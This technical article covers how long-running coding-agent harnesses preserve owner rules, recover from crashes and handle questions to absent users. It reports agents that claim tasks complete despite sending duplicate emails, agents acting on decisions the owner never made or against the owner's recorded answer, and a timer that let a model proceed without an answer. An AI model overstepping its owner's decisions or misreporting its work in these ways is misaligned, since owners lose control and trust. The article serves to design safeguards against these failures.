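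The feature list preserves the task across resets as the initializer understood it, which may not be what the owner wanted. The owner can correct the list by reading it early. If the initializer runs at 22:00, the owner can check the list before going to bed and notice that it has no entry for old refunds. If nobody reads it, the omission carries over into every session, because each one works from the same file.

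### What newer models made unnecessary

Anthropic has since dropped the context resets from this design. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish tasks too early as it approached its perceived context limit, a behavior sometimes called "context anxiety". Resets fixed this, but compaction did not, because the same agent carried on in the same conversation. When the engineers ran the same harness with Opus 4.5, the behavior was gone and the resets had become "dead weight".

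Rajasekaran's three-agent experiment at Anthropic therefore ran without resets. Each agent worked in one continuous session, with automatic compaction when the context window filled. Opus 4.5 had still failed to build the website in November, but for other reasons. It tried to do too much at once and mistook a half-built site for a finished one. A feature list can help with these planning and checking problems whether or not the harness clears the window.

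Anthropic concludes that every part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated. Rajasekaran first tried cutting the harness back drastically but could not match the original's performance, and then switched to removing one part at a time. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

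The current prompting guide still suggests considering a context reset instead of compaction, because the latest models are very good at working out the state of a project from its files. For models that track their remaining context, the guide also offers a prompt telling them that compaction is automatic and that they should not stop early.

This evidence is mostly about whether the agent finishes good work. Coding evaluations would not show whether the agent lost an owner's rule about refund records overnight, since the code could pass every test either way. A builder can sensibly remove resets when a new model makes them useless, but that is no reason to remove the mechanism that restores the owner's instructions.

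### Restoring the owner's rules and answers

The safest way to restore a standing rule after a summary is to read it again from the file where the person wrote it. Claude Code does this for the main instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`, at the top of a project. Its behavior depends on where an instruction came from, as Anthropic documents:

| Where the instruction is | What happens after compaction |
|---|---|
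| The harness's standing instructions | Unchanged, because they are outside the conversation |
| The main `CLAUDE.md` file | The harness reads it again from disk |
| Notes that Claude saved automatically | The harness reads them again from disk |
| A rule limited to certain files, or a `CLAUDE.md` in a subfolder | Lost until Claude reads a matching file again |
| A message in the conversation | Survives only as far as the summary includes it |

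The behavior in the fourth row could surprise even a careful owner. Suppose the rule "never change stored refunds" applies only to files in `src/refunds/`. It loads when the model first reads a file there and is lost at the next summary. If the model then runs a database command that would change stored refunds, without opening any of those files, it won't have the rule in context. Anthropic advises moving any rule that must persist to the main file.

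Joshi proposes that a harness restore three things after every summary: the standing rules from their source, the person's typed messages word for word up to a size limit, and facts the harness has measured, such as which files changed and which commands fail. But in a probe, Joshi found that this can still miss a decision the person made by clicking an option, because the harness stores the click as a tool result, not a typed message. Joshi counts this finding as believed rather than tested, but clearing old tool results would also lose the decision.

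This could happen to the shop. Suppose the owner stays at the keyboard for a few minutes, and at 22:10 the model asks whether refund records from before the move must stay readable. The owner clicks "Yes, keep them readable" and goes to bed. At 01:00 the context window fills up.

| Time | Careless harness | Careful harness |
|---|---|---|
| 22:10 | Stores "option 1" as a tool result | Also saves the question, the chosen words and the fact that the owner chose them to a decisions file |
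| 01:00 | Continues from a summary: "Refund format discussed with owner. Next: convert refund table." | Uses the same summary, then adds the main rules and the decisions file word for word |
| 01:10 | Runs the model's command to convert the table, and the old records become unreadable | Sends the model the owner's decision with its next request, and the model writes code that can read both formats |

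The summary is the same in both cases. Nothing in it is false, since the owner did discuss the refund format, but it leaves out the owner's decision, and "discussed with owner" makes the conversion look approved. An owner who returned to this log at 07:00 would find that the agent had asked the right question and received a clear answer, then acted against it.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a similar loss in long-term memory, which it calls authority collapse. When a system merges its notes, it may keep a claim but drop the limits on how the agent may use it. For example, "The owner is considering deleting old accounts" could become "delete old accounts". This happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labeling each stored note with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions. Such labels would also help in Claude Code,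 because the notes that return after compaction can mix rules the owner wrote with text the model chose to save.

A decisions file must also handle changes of mind. If the owner says refund records can be deleted and ten minutes later says they must be kept, the file should no longer contain the first answer as a current instruction. In the same work, memories that only added entries performed worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while removing contradicted entries maintained accuracy.

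The model may still fail to follow restored text. In Claude Code, hooks run as code, so compaction doesn't affect them. A hook that blocks any command touching the refund table would have stopped the conversion at 01:10 even in the careless harness, provided it recognized the command.

### When the process stops

After a crash, the files the agent edited are still on disk, and an email it sent is still in the recipients' inboxes. But if the harness kept the conversation only in memory, the agent has no record of sending that email.

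As *LogAct* (2026) explains, databases use write-ahead logging to recover after a restart, which means they write a description of each transaction to a log before changing the stored data. Some programs always do the same thing with the same input, so they can rebuild their state by replaying such a log from the beginning. An agent can't safely do this, because the model may reply differently the second time and rerunning every command in the log would resend every email.

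The harness can still use the log as a record. In Joshi's scheme, the log is append-only, so the harness never rewrites old lines. It records a tool call with side effects before the tool starts, and each result before showing it to anyone. If the process dies, the log may contain a call without a result. On restart, the harness closes the interrupted turn and gives that call a stand-in result, "outcome unknown, check before repeating". A stricter harness does not continue until a person has resolved the uncertainty. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, passes each line to the operating system without forcing it onto the disk, so its log survives a killed process but not necessarily a power failure.

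Where the log is stored also matters. Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running work, originally kept the session log, the model loop and the tools together in one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. When a container stopped responding, engineers found it hard to tell whether the cause was the harness, the network or the container itself.

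Anthropic then separated the three parts. The session is an append-only log stored outside both the loop and the tools. The harness adds events to it with `emitEvent` as it works. If the harness crashes, the service starts a new one with `wake(sessionId)`, which fetches the log with `getSession` and resumes from the last event. The harness now calls the container with the tools as a separate component. If the container fails, the harness reports a tool error to the model, which can retry in a new container.

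The separation also helps when the context window fills up. Compaction changes only what the model receives, while the session log keeps the original events, and the harness can retrieve any stretch of them with `getEvents`. An answer that the owner clicked at 22:10 would still be in the log after ten summaries. But a model that doesn't know about the answer has little reason to look for it, so the careful harness adds the owner's decisions back to the context itself.

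Recovery varies a lot between products. Cloudflare's *Harnesses* compares those that run on its platform. Some, such as Pi, resume interrupted work automatically. With Claude Code and Codex, a turn interrupted by the loss of its container fails by default, but an optional setting reruns it. Either way, edits made since the last file snapshot can be lost. If an overnight job is a single turn, rerunning it could repeat everything the agent did outside its own files. Plain command-line agents have no automatic recovery in Cloudflare's examples.

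### A crash after an email to customers

Suppose the shop has allowed the agent to email its 1,460 customers about the new payment page. At 03:20:05 the harness logs the call and passes the message to the mail service. The service accepts it, but the process dies before the harness can record the result. At 03:21:00 a new process opens the log and adds the second of these lines:

```
03:20:05  call 412  send email to 1,460 customers   started
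03:21:00  call 412  outcome unknown, check before repeating
```

Without the first line, the new process would have no record that the agent had tried to send the email, and the model would probably send it again. The stand-in result is true whether or not the email was sent. Marking the call as failed could also lead the model to send a duplicate. Marking it as successful would be correct this time, but if the process had died a second earlier, before the email was sent, the customers would never have heard about the change.

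Searching the Sent folder, the obvious check, can mislead the agent. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built a test environment in which the Sent folder updates two minutes late. At 03:21:00 the folder would still be empty, whether or not the email had gone out. Some requests are also still in transit when the agent checks, and take effect later.

After making a call, the agent has to wait for the longest time the request can remain in progress, plus the delay before its effect becomes visible, before relying on the folder. If these are 90 seconds and two minutes, the earliest safe check for a call made at 03:20:05 is at 03:23:35.

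If nobody knows Δ, no amount of checking can guarantee that customers get exactly one email. Li's proof compares two situations. In the first, the original request never arrived, so an agent that always completes the task must resend the email by some time *T* after the call. In the second, the original request is still in progress and will take effect later than *T* + λ. Every check gives the same result in both situations until the agent resends, so it resends in both. In the second situation, the customers then get two emails.

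An idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request, avoids the problem. A service that supports such keys carries out each request at most once, so the agent can safely resend it with the same key. The harness must write the key to the log before making the call, because a new process that generates a different key after a crash will send a second email.

Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 episodes, using timeouts and server errors instead of crashes. These failures leave the agent unsure whether its action went through, much as a crash does. Frontier models explicitly told to act exactly once repeated an action in only 0.5 percent of episodes when an immediate check could show what had happened, but in 56 percent when the original request was still in progress. Offering a key for every action that changed something lowered the overall rate of duplicates from 28 to 4 percent. Switching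 harnesses made little difference. In 90 percent of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so the shop's owner probably would not learn about a second email from the closing message at 07:00.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested actual crashes followed by a replay. The harness with a full set of safeguards, including an action log, keys and a step that compares the log with the outside system, repeated none of 200 actions. Each of the simpler versions repeated 117. Removing only the comparison step still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes after an action had taken effect, the harness could not determine what had happened. For the shop, a key would prevent a second email to the customers, but the agent would still need the comparison to find out whether they had received the first.

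The full version handled about a seventh as much work in the same time as a version that kept running when its safeguards failed. The slowdown could matter for a busy service, but would hardly matter for one email a night. Xu's test used only 24 constructed cases, so the exact rates may not apply to other systems.

The shop's mail service may offer neither a key nor a known limit on delays. In Li's test environment, an agent can then ask a simulated operator, who replies after 15 minutes, but the shop has nobody to ask until 07:00. The shop's agent can check the folder again after a few minutes and record the email as sent if it appears there. Otherwise, it can leave the question for the owner and continue with the code. A payment notice that arrives at 07:10 does less harm than two notices during the night, which customers might mistake for fraud.

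The log also has to record the owner's actions. Joshi warns that messages waiting only in memory disappear when the process restarts, and that a crash marker can remain after a deliberate stop. If the owner pressed Stop at 03:00 and the computer restarted at 03:20, a harness that still had the marker would resume the migration.

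## Giving the agent a way to ask a person, and deciding what happens without an answer

The agent needs a way to ask its owner a question before a log can preserve the answer. When the model asks by calling a tool, the result has to come from a person, so it may take hours or never arrive.

### A question as a tool call

Claude Code's tool for this is `AskUserQuestion`. Suppose that at 23:10 the shop's agent reaches the refund code and finds that the new library can't read the old records. The model fills in a form, here in the format that Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* documents:

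```
{
  "questions": [{
    "question": "Must refunds made before the move stay readable?",
    "header": "Old refunds",
    "options": [
      { "label": "Keep readable",
        "description": "Write code for both formats. Stored data
                        stays as it is." },
      { "label": "Convert table",
        "description": "Simpler code, but nobody can open the old
                        records afterwards." }
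    ],
    "multiSelect": false
  }]
}
```

A developer who builds an application on this harness supplies a function called `canUseTool`. The harness passes the form to that function and pauses the run until the function returns. Meanwhile the application can show the question in a terminal, on a web page or on a phone. If the owner picks the first option, the application sends back the original question with the answer attached:

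```
"answers": {
  "Must refunds made before the move stay readable?": "Keep readable"
}
```

The model receives this as the result of its tool call, and the turn continues.

One call can hold one to four questions, each with two to four options. The model writes all of them, and the application can't add its own questions. The application can add a field for typing a different answer. The refund question needs this field because the owner might want to keep only the last seven years of records, or to call the accountant first.

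The answer contains only the chosen option's label, so the label should make sense without its description. "Keep readable" would still mean something in a later summary, while "Yes" or "Option 1" might not. Each answer is keyed by its question's text, so two questions with identical wording would share one entry.

The same function also receives approval requests, so the application has to check the tool's name to tell them apart from questions. An application that allowed every request would send the question back without an answer.

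Some agents can't use `AskUserQuestion`. A developer may restrict an agent to a list of tools that doesn't include it, and Anthropic withholds it from subagents, the helpers to which a main agent hands parts of a job. If a subagent is working on the refund code, the question reaches the owner only if the subagent mentions the problem in its report and the main agent recognizes that the owner should decide.

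The owner also has to find out that a question is waiting. Claude Code can run a script of the user's choice when a background session needs input, and that script could send a message to the owner's phone.

### Decisions, manual steps and questions that don't block

OpenClaw's `ask_user` tool is similar in form. It takes one to three questions with two to four options each and automatically adds a free-text answer. According to OpenClaw's *Ask user*, the person can reply in the program's own windows or in Discord, Slack or Telegram, where a single question can appear as a row of buttons. Visible child sessions get the tool, but hidden subagents don't. A child session's question also appears in the parent conversation, labeled with the session it came from.

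Under OpenClaw's instructions, the model should use the tool only for decisions that belong to the user, not to confirm its own plan or ask whether it may proceed. It should put its recommended option first and mark it as recommended. This makes answering faster, but an owner who reads the refund question half asleep could easily tap the first button.

`ask_user` has a second form, `requiredAction`, for steps that only a person can do. For example, a payment provider may not open a test account until the owner signs in. The model states what is blocking the work, gives instructions and can add a link. The person then reports that the step is ready to check, skips it, or stops the task. The form has no field for a typed answer because a description of the account wouldn't let the agent continue.

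Neither form is for passwords or keys, which OpenClaw collects through a separate tool. That tool shows a masked prompt and stores the value without putting it in the chat, the transcript or the model's context. But Docker's *User Prompt Tool* documentation lists collecting credentials among the uses of its ordinary question tool. A key typed as an answer becomes part of the history, which the harness sends to the model again at every step.

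All of these questions hold up the run. Codex can also ask asynchronous questions, which let the agent keep working. OpenClaw shows them in a panel above the message box, and the answer goes back as an ordinary chat message. If a later run finishes successfully while a question is still open, the panel drops it, but the transcript keeps it with a button for answering late. OpenClaw specifies that dropping a question from the panel does not answer it, grant permission or mark the task complete.

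If the shop's agent asked its question asynchronously at 23:10, it could work on the checkout page overnight. But asking this way would not by itself stop the agent from working on the refund code. Either the model has to recognize which work depends on the answer, or the harness has to block that work.

### Questions from connected services, and a pause that outlives its process

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Its elicitation feature lets an MCP server, the program that offers the tools, ask the user its own questions. Claude Code added support for elicitation in version 2.1.76. According to *Claude Code Digest* (2026), a server can pause mid-task and request structured input through a dialog or a browser page. Before that, a tool that needed a sign-in halfway through either failed or relied on fragile workarounds.

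For the shop, the payment provider's server might request a choice between two merchant accounts. The request comes from the server rather than the model or the harness, so the dialog should show which service sent it. An owner may reasonably trust the payment provider's server more than one that the agent connected to for a minor job.

A question that waits overnight also has to survive the night. Claude Code's callback can stay pending indefinitely, but only while the process is running. If the person might take longer than that, Anthropic recommends a hook that returns the decision `defer` before the tool runs. The process can then exit, and a later one resumes from the saved session. For the shop, it would go like this:

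| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 23:10 | The model calls `AskUserQuestion`. The hook stores the question where the owner will see it and returns `defer`. The process exits. |
| 03:20 | The computer restarts. The question is safe, because no running process was holding it. |
| 07:00 | The owner answers. The application resumes the saved session and supplies the answer. |

The developer has to build the parts around the pause, including the place where the question is stored and the program that resumes the session. OpenClaw instead keeps a pending question in the running process. If that process restarts, OpenClaw doesn't count the restart as an answer or a completed step, so the agent doesn't mistake it for approval. However, the question may be gone before the owner sees it.

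A durable pause keeps the question from being lost, but the whole session still stops at 23:10, which delays hours of work that have nothing to do with refunds.

### What an answer may authorize

Suppose the owner picks "Convert table". The agent now knows which result the owner wants, but the owner has not approved a particular command on the live database and may not know that there is no backup. In OpenClaw, answering a question gives the agent no additional permissions, so the command still has to pass the ordinary permission check. Without this rule, a model could widen its own permissions by asking a broad question and getting a "yes".

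The answer has to come from the right person too. On chat channels, OpenClaw accepts a typed reply only if the sender's current permissions match those of the person whose run raised the question. Anthropic's *v2.1.198* release notes state that subagents treat messages from the agent that launched them as normal direction, but never as the user's approval. In another release, Anthropic changed the notices that Claude Code adds to the conversation when a background task finishes so that they state that no human input has occurred. Otherwise, the model could act on an approval that existed only as made-up text in the transcript.

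Matching answers to questions can be difficult. If the owner types "keep them" into the message box instead of pressing a button, OpenClaw treats the text as the answer when only one question is open. When the form holds several questions, it passes the text to the model as a new instruction rather than guessing which question the owner meant. Claude Code has a separate field for general replies. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had trouble with this in June 2026. A user reported in *AskQuestion*, a thread on Cursor's forum, that the tool sometimes passed on the wrong text as a typed answer and sometimes reported an interruption although the user had replied. The model can't detect the wrong text because it looks like any other answer.

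OpenClaw requires the model to verify a manual step after the owner reports it done. When the owner clicks the button after signing in to the payment provider, the model receives the status `ready_to_verify`. It must then check the account again with the tool that ran into the problem, and it continues only if the account is there. Opening the link doesn't count as completing the step. The check catches cases where the owner clicked too early or the sign-in appeared to work but didn't.

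### Silence that looked like an answer

In spring 2026, Cursor's question tool sometimes sent the model an answer that nobody had given: "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have." In the forum report *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, Devin Baillie describes an overnight session in which this happened after about 44 seconds. Baillie then had the agent ask eight more sets of questions over about 15 hours and submitted no answers. The tool marked all eight as skipped, after between 18 minutes and 3 hours 17 minutes. In at least one case, it did so while Baillie was filling in the form.

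Cursor's staff traced the problem to the dialog's network connection, which could close after a long idle period. The pending question then resolved with an empty result, which the program translated into the sentence about skipping. The model received the same sentence after a deliberate skip, so its input did not show that nobody had seen the question.

Baillie proposed a separate message for a timeout. Cursor chose to remove the cause of the timeout instead. According to another forum thread, *Problem with cursor skipping the questions*, the editor keeps the connection alive while a question is waiting. If the connection drops for some other reason, the question stays open after the connection returns.

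Making the agent wait for an answer took several attempts. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user of a mid-June build tested an untouched form, a half-typed answer and an option selected but not submitted. All three timed out, although staff believed the build already included the change. The form stayed on screen after timing out and accepted answers that had no effect. Staff later told Baillie that the agent keeps waiting from version 3.10 on.

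Waiting for an answer can also cause bugs. *Chat goes into a soft lock if you don't respond* describes a Cursor user who left a question unanswered overnight. In the morning the chat accepted a new message, but no reply came until the user restarted the editor. A harness meant to wait eight hours should be tested with a wait that long, which developers working at their own desks may rarely do.

### The 60-second timer in Claude Code

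Anthropic deliberately added a timer to Claude Code in version 2.1.198, released on July 1, 2026. If an `AskUserQuestion` dialog sat idle for 60 seconds, it closed itself, and the harness told the model that the user might be away from the keyboard and that it should proceed using its best judgment. *Claude Code: Anatomy of a Misfeature* (Alders, 2026) quotes what the model then wrote in one of Alders's own sessions: "The user stepped away. I'll proceed with best judgment."

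The dialog showed a countdown only in the last 20 seconds, according to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, an opinion piece that summarizes Alders's analysis of the program. If someone answered part of a form and then stepped away, the harness would submit the partial answers and leave the rest to the model.

Anthropic's release notes for that version list more than 30 changes, some as minor as how a double-click selects a web address, but don't mention the timer. They do announce another default that replaces a question with an action. Background agents that finish code work now save it, upload it and open a draft pull request "instead of stopping to ask".

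Alders gives the sequence of events, with times in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1, 20:45 | Anthropic publishes the notes for version 2.1.198. |
| July 2, 02:54 | Aleksey Nogin reports the behavior on GitHub as issue 73125. |
| July 2, 03:45 | A commenter posts an undocumented setting that changes the timer. |
| July 2 | Version 2.1.199 comes out. Its notes do not mention the timer either. |
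| July 3, 16:52 | Anthropic publishes the notes for version 2.1.200, which reverses the default. |
| July 4, 18:04 | The issue is closed. |

Alders acknowledges using Claude Code to research this timeline. The most important parts match Anthropic's own notes. The reversal came about 38 hours after the report, and by the time Alders wrote, the issue had 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments.

Those numbers measure annoyance, not how often the model guessed wrong or how much harm its wrong guesses did. Most of the published complaints are about the principle of proceeding without an answer. In *make claude code wait for your answer again*, timonweb objects that a minute is too little time to answer. Alders asks what happens when several agents ask questions within the same minute, or when an agent is deploying software.

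Thariq, the Anthropic developer who built the tool and made the change, replied on the discussion site Hacker News that the timer was an attempt to stop questions from unexpectedly blocking long jobs, which users had reported. Thariq said feedback inside the company had been good, but apologized and wrote that the timer should have been optional and in the release notes. Thariq added that the tool had not been meant as a safety gate, but "I realize it has evolved in that direction for some users."

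Thariq was trying to solve a real problem. One user replied that they had left Claude running, hoping for hours of work, and returned to find it had stopped early on to ask a question. Others objected more to the process than to the idea, and wondered how one developer could change such a widely used tool for everyone without an announcement.

The timer never applied to permission prompts or plan approvals, but that would not have protected an owner who had approved file edits in advance, or people who turn off permission prompts altogether. In those cases, the agent's question was the only remaining chance for a person to step in before the decision, and the timer removed that chance.

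In version 2.1.200, Anthropic made questions wait for an answer by default and kept the timer as an option. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* lists the choices as 60 seconds, 5 minutes, 10 minutes or never. The harness reads the setting only from the user's own configuration, so a shared project can't switch the timer on for everyone who opens it. Classmethod also describes the timer as accepting the preselected option, while the July version let the model choose. The difference may matter little to the owner, since the model wrote the options.

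### Who sets the deadline

Codex has a similar timer, but controls it through an optional field in its question tool called `autoResolutionMs`. If the field is present, the program showing the question may resolve it after that many milliseconds. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) explains two ways to prevent this for questions that Codex asks while planning. The user can instruct Codex to leave the field out, which works only if the model follows the instruction, or install a hook that removes it. As of July 31, 2026, a request for a proper off switch was still open.

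In OpenClaw, too, the model can choose how long to wait, but the harness keeps the wait between 30 seconds and an hour. The default is 15 minutes. If nobody answers an ordinary question in time, the model receives the status `no_answer` and continues with its best judgment. But if a manual step expires, the agent may continue only with work that doesn't depend on it.

| | Default wait | Without an answer |
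|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.198 | 60 seconds | The model uses its best judgment |
| Claude Code since 2.1.200 | No limit | The run stays paused |
| OpenClaw, ordinary question | 15 minutes | The model uses its best judgment |
| OpenClaw, manual step | 15 minutes | Dependent work stays blocked |
| Cursor since 3.10 | No limit | The run stays paused |

A fifteen-minute wait is sensible when someone has stepped away briefly, but it is too short when the owner is asleep. Even the one-hour maximum is too short then, because a question asked at 23:10 would expire by 00:10.

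OpenClaw's two rules also don't suit the refund question. Whether to keep old records is a decision, so the agent would send it as an ordinary question and guess if no one answered. A wrong guess here could do more lasting damage than a missed sign-in. A builder could fix this by adding a mark for decisions that must stay blocked and having the harness treat them like manual steps.

The owner has only until the shortest applicable time limit to answer a question, which may be sooner than the stated deadline. Most harnesses limit how long any tool may run so that a stuck command can't hold up the agent forever, and this limit can also cut off a question. When OpenClaw runs on top of Codex, ordinary tool calls get 90 seconds by default, so OpenClaw gives question tools their own waiting time plus 30 seconds. But a pending question doesn't extend the time limit on the model's current attempt,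 so the run can still end before the question does.

### Refusing at once when nobody is there

With a timer, the harness has to guess from silence that the person has left. It can avoid guessing by establishing beforehand whether someone is watching the turn. If someone is, the harness waits for an answer when the model asks a question. Otherwise, it immediately refuses anything that needs a person and returns the refusal to the model as the tool result.

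An immediate refusal costs no time, and it can't be mistaken for consent if its wording is clear. A bare "refused" would be a poor result, because the model might look for another way to finish the refund code. The shop's harness could return this:

```
Nobody can answer before 07:00. This is not permission to choose.
Save the question in QUESTIONS.md. Leave refund code and refund data
as they are. Continue with work that does not depend on the answer.
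```

The harness still has to detect whether a turn is being watched. Joshi's test, which checks who sent the starting message, would count the shop's whole night as watched. The simplest remedy is a setting that the owner switches to "away until 07:00". One user in the Hacker News discussion did something similar in the prompt and reported fairly good results. They told Claude that they were going to make dinner and what to do in the next two hours. A prompt like this influences what the model does, but a harness setting could also change how the question tool behaves.

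A harness can also err in the other direction and treat every turn as unwatched. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco was frustrated that Claude Code kept starting work that Milco had not requested. When Milco looked for the reason, the agent produced a paragraph from its standing instructions that included the line "The user is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task". The agent supplied this wording, so it may not be exact. If it is right, the model had been told that nobody was there whether or not this was true, and a model with that instruction has little reason to use its question tool even while the user is looking at the screen.

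### The refund question at 23:10

Suppose six hours of work remain when the question comes up at 23:10. One hour of that work depends on the answer, and the other five hours are unrelated to refunds. The owner returns at 07:00 and answers immediately.

| Policy | Work left at 07:00 | Finished if the guess is right | Finished if the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the owner | 6 hours | No guess: 13:00 | No guess: 13:00 |
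| Guess after 60 seconds | None, or 1 hour to redo | 05:11 | 08:00 at best |
| Guess after 15 minutes | None, or 1 hour to redo | 05:25 | 08:00 at best |
| Set aside only the refund work | 1 hour | No guess: 08:00 | No guess: 08:00 |

Waiting keeps the records safe but leaves the agent idle for 7 hours and 50 minutes. Claude Code now waits by default, though complaints about idle agents led to the timer.

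The two guessing policies are almost the same for an owner who is asleep. The longer wait delays the work by 14 minutes and would help only if the owner were still up at, say, 23:20. If the agent guesses correctly under either policy, it finishes the job before the owner gets up. If it guesses wrong, it has to redo the refund code, and "at best" in the table assumes that the old records still exist.

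If the agent sets the refund work aside, it finishes everything else at 04:10 and waits until 07:00, when the owner answers one question. The migration is complete an hour later. Guessing isn't worth the risk to the shop, even if the model usually guesses right, because it would save the owner only that hour and may destroy the records.

The result depends on how much of the work can be done without the answer. If the agent had to settle the refund format before it could write anything else, setting the question aside would be no better than waiting. A planning session at 22:00 would then be better, since Claude tends to ask more questions in planning mode.

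Setting work aside also takes preparation. A blocking call to `AskUserQuestion` would stop the agent at 23:10 even if the owner wanted it to continue with other work, so the harness needs either asynchronous questions or the immediate refusal described above. A hook should block edits to the refund code and commands on the refund table until the owner has answered, because the model might misjudge which work depends on the answer. The old library also has to stay installed next to the new one. Otherwise the checkout page would work at 04:10 but refunds would not, and the agent would have a reason to fix refunds before anybody had decided how.

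## Deciding when the agent should ask

The shop's agent makes hundreds of choices overnight, from what to name new functions to what to do with the refund records. The owner might as well do the migration by hand if the agent asks about all of them, but if it never asked, it would settle the refund question alone. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *LHAW* that an agent should ideally ask when the expected value of the answer outweighs the burden of getting it, and otherwise keep working.

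### The price of a question

The comparison needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong guess, in minutes of rework.
- *a* is the time the person spends reading and answering the question.
- *w* is the time the run stands idle until the answer arrives.

The agent should ask if *pL* > *a* + *w*. This assumes that the person's answer resolves the agent's uncertainty and that a minute of waiting matters as much as a minute of the person's time.

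Suppose the agent can't tell whether the new checkout page should show prices with or without tax. It has a 30 percent chance of guessing wrong, and a wrong guess would take 90 minutes to fix, so the expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × 90 = 27 minutes. Asking would take 4 minutes of the owner's time and hold up the run for 20, a total of 24 minutes, so it is slightly better than guessing. If the agent can do other work while it waits, asking takes only the owner's 4 minutes and is clearly better. If the mistake would take just 10 minutes to fix, the expected loss is 3 minutes, less than the owner's 4, and the agent should guess.

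| Rework after a wrong guess | While the question is open | Expected loss from guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | The run waits | 27 | 24 | Ask, barely |
| 90 minutes | Other work continues | 27 | 4 | Ask |
| 10 minutes | The run waits | 3 | 24 | Guess |
| 10 minutes | Other work continues | 3 | 4 | Guess, barely |

In the first row, asking and guessing are so close that the better choice depends on the assumptions. If one answer in five doesn't settle the question, asking saves only 0.8 × 27 = 21.6 minutes, and guessing is better. If an idle minute of the run counts as a quarter of a minute of a person's time, which seems more realistic when there is no deadline, asking takes the equivalent of 9 minutes and is clearly better.

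The model has to supply *p*, but the harness strongly affects the other three. Asynchronous questions reduce *w*, a clear form reduces *a*, and file snapshots reduce *L* because they make a bad edit easy to undo. The formula leaves out one effect that Pu and colleagues include: a person who gets too many questions loses confidence in the agent.

The rule gives a bad answer for the refund question at 23:10. Even if the agent sets the refund work aside, asking delays it by an hour and takes 4 minutes of the owner's time. A wrong guess would mean an hour of rework, so at a 30 percent chance of error, the expected loss from guessing is 18 minutes. The agent should therefore guess if rework is the only loss counted.

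### What the rule misses

Rework time is the wrong measure of a mistake that nobody can undo. If the refund question takes 64 minutes and the chance of error is 30 percent, asking is worthwhile once a wrong guess would lose more than 64 / 0.3, or about 213 minutes. Losing the records would surely set the shop back further than that. But if *L* were 100 hours, the question would be worth asking at any chance of error above about 1 percent, and it would be unwise to rely on a model to distinguish 1 percent from half a percent. The expected loss is also an average over many runs, and the shop can lose its records only once. For irreversible steps, it is safer to require a question whatever chance of error the model estimates.

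Overconfidence causes trouble in ordinary cases too. Suppose a wrong guess would lead to 90 minutes of rework. If the agent puts its chance of error at 5 percent when it is really 30, it computes an expected loss of 4.5 minutes instead of 27 and guesses instead of asking. A builder can partly avoid this by treating a choice between two options as a coin toss, which is the worst case. At *p* = 0.5, a question that takes 4 minutes is worth asking if the rework would take more than 8 minutes, and a question that takes 24 minutes is worth asking if the rework would take more than 48. This doesn't help if the model fails to detect that there is a choice to make.

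Some questions also have no existing answer for the model to guess. Until somebody asks, the owner may not have decided whether old refunds must stay readable. Even if the model could predict the owner's decision 95 percent of the time, the owner might reasonably want to make it. The rule assigns no penalty to a correct guess, so it doesn't account for that preference.

### Do models notice what is missing?

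To test whether models ask for input, researchers take tasks that models can already do, remove important information, and give the agent a simulated user who has it. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Ambig-SWE*, using another model to shorten the descriptions of 500 real software problems. When the prompt required agents to interact with the user, success rates were up to 74 percent higher than when they worked alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with the full descriptions.

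When asking was optional, whether the model asked depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of complete descriptions on which the model asked needlessly, and the second is the percentage of incomplete ones on which it failed to ask.

| Model | "You can ask" | "Check that nothing is missing" | "Asking is critical" |
|---|---|---|---|
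| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 / 44 | 10 / 42 | 3 / 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 / 81 | 24 / 9 | 36 / 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 / 57 | 95 / 9 | 93 / 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

(The column headings paraphrase the prompts.) Strong encouragement reduced both errors for Claude Sonnet 4. It made Llama ask about nearly everything, which shows no better judgment than never asking, and none of the prompts got Qwen 3 Coder to ask anything. These models are old, but the table shows why counting questions is of little use without knowing how many were needed.

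The questions also differed in quality. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder asked straight away and used about six questions per task to get about as much information as Sonnet 4 got with four.

Pu and colleagues extended the method in February 2026 to 285 altered tasks in tool use, office work and software repair. Agents asked questions in anywhere from 97 percent of runs (GPT-5.2 on tool use) to none (Gemini 3 Flash on software repair). On the tool-use tasks, being able to ask raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 47 to 78 percent, compared with 100 percent when it had complete instructions. Vague wording could do more harm than leaving a detail out. When an instruction mentioned "the file", the agent often picked one confidently, whereas deleting the reference could make the gap easier to notice.

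An agent can benefit without asking often. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system designed for people to work alongside and tests it on 162 tasks from GAIA, a general test of AI assistants. When a more capable model played the user, the agent asked for help in only 4.3 percent of tasks, or about seven, and the success rate rose to 42.6 percent. When the user had extra information about the task, the agent asked for help in 10 percent of tasks but relied on the user for the final answer in 18 percent. The user evidently did more than answer requests for help, so the gain doesn't measure the value of the agent's questions alone.

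### Finding the gaps without asking about everything

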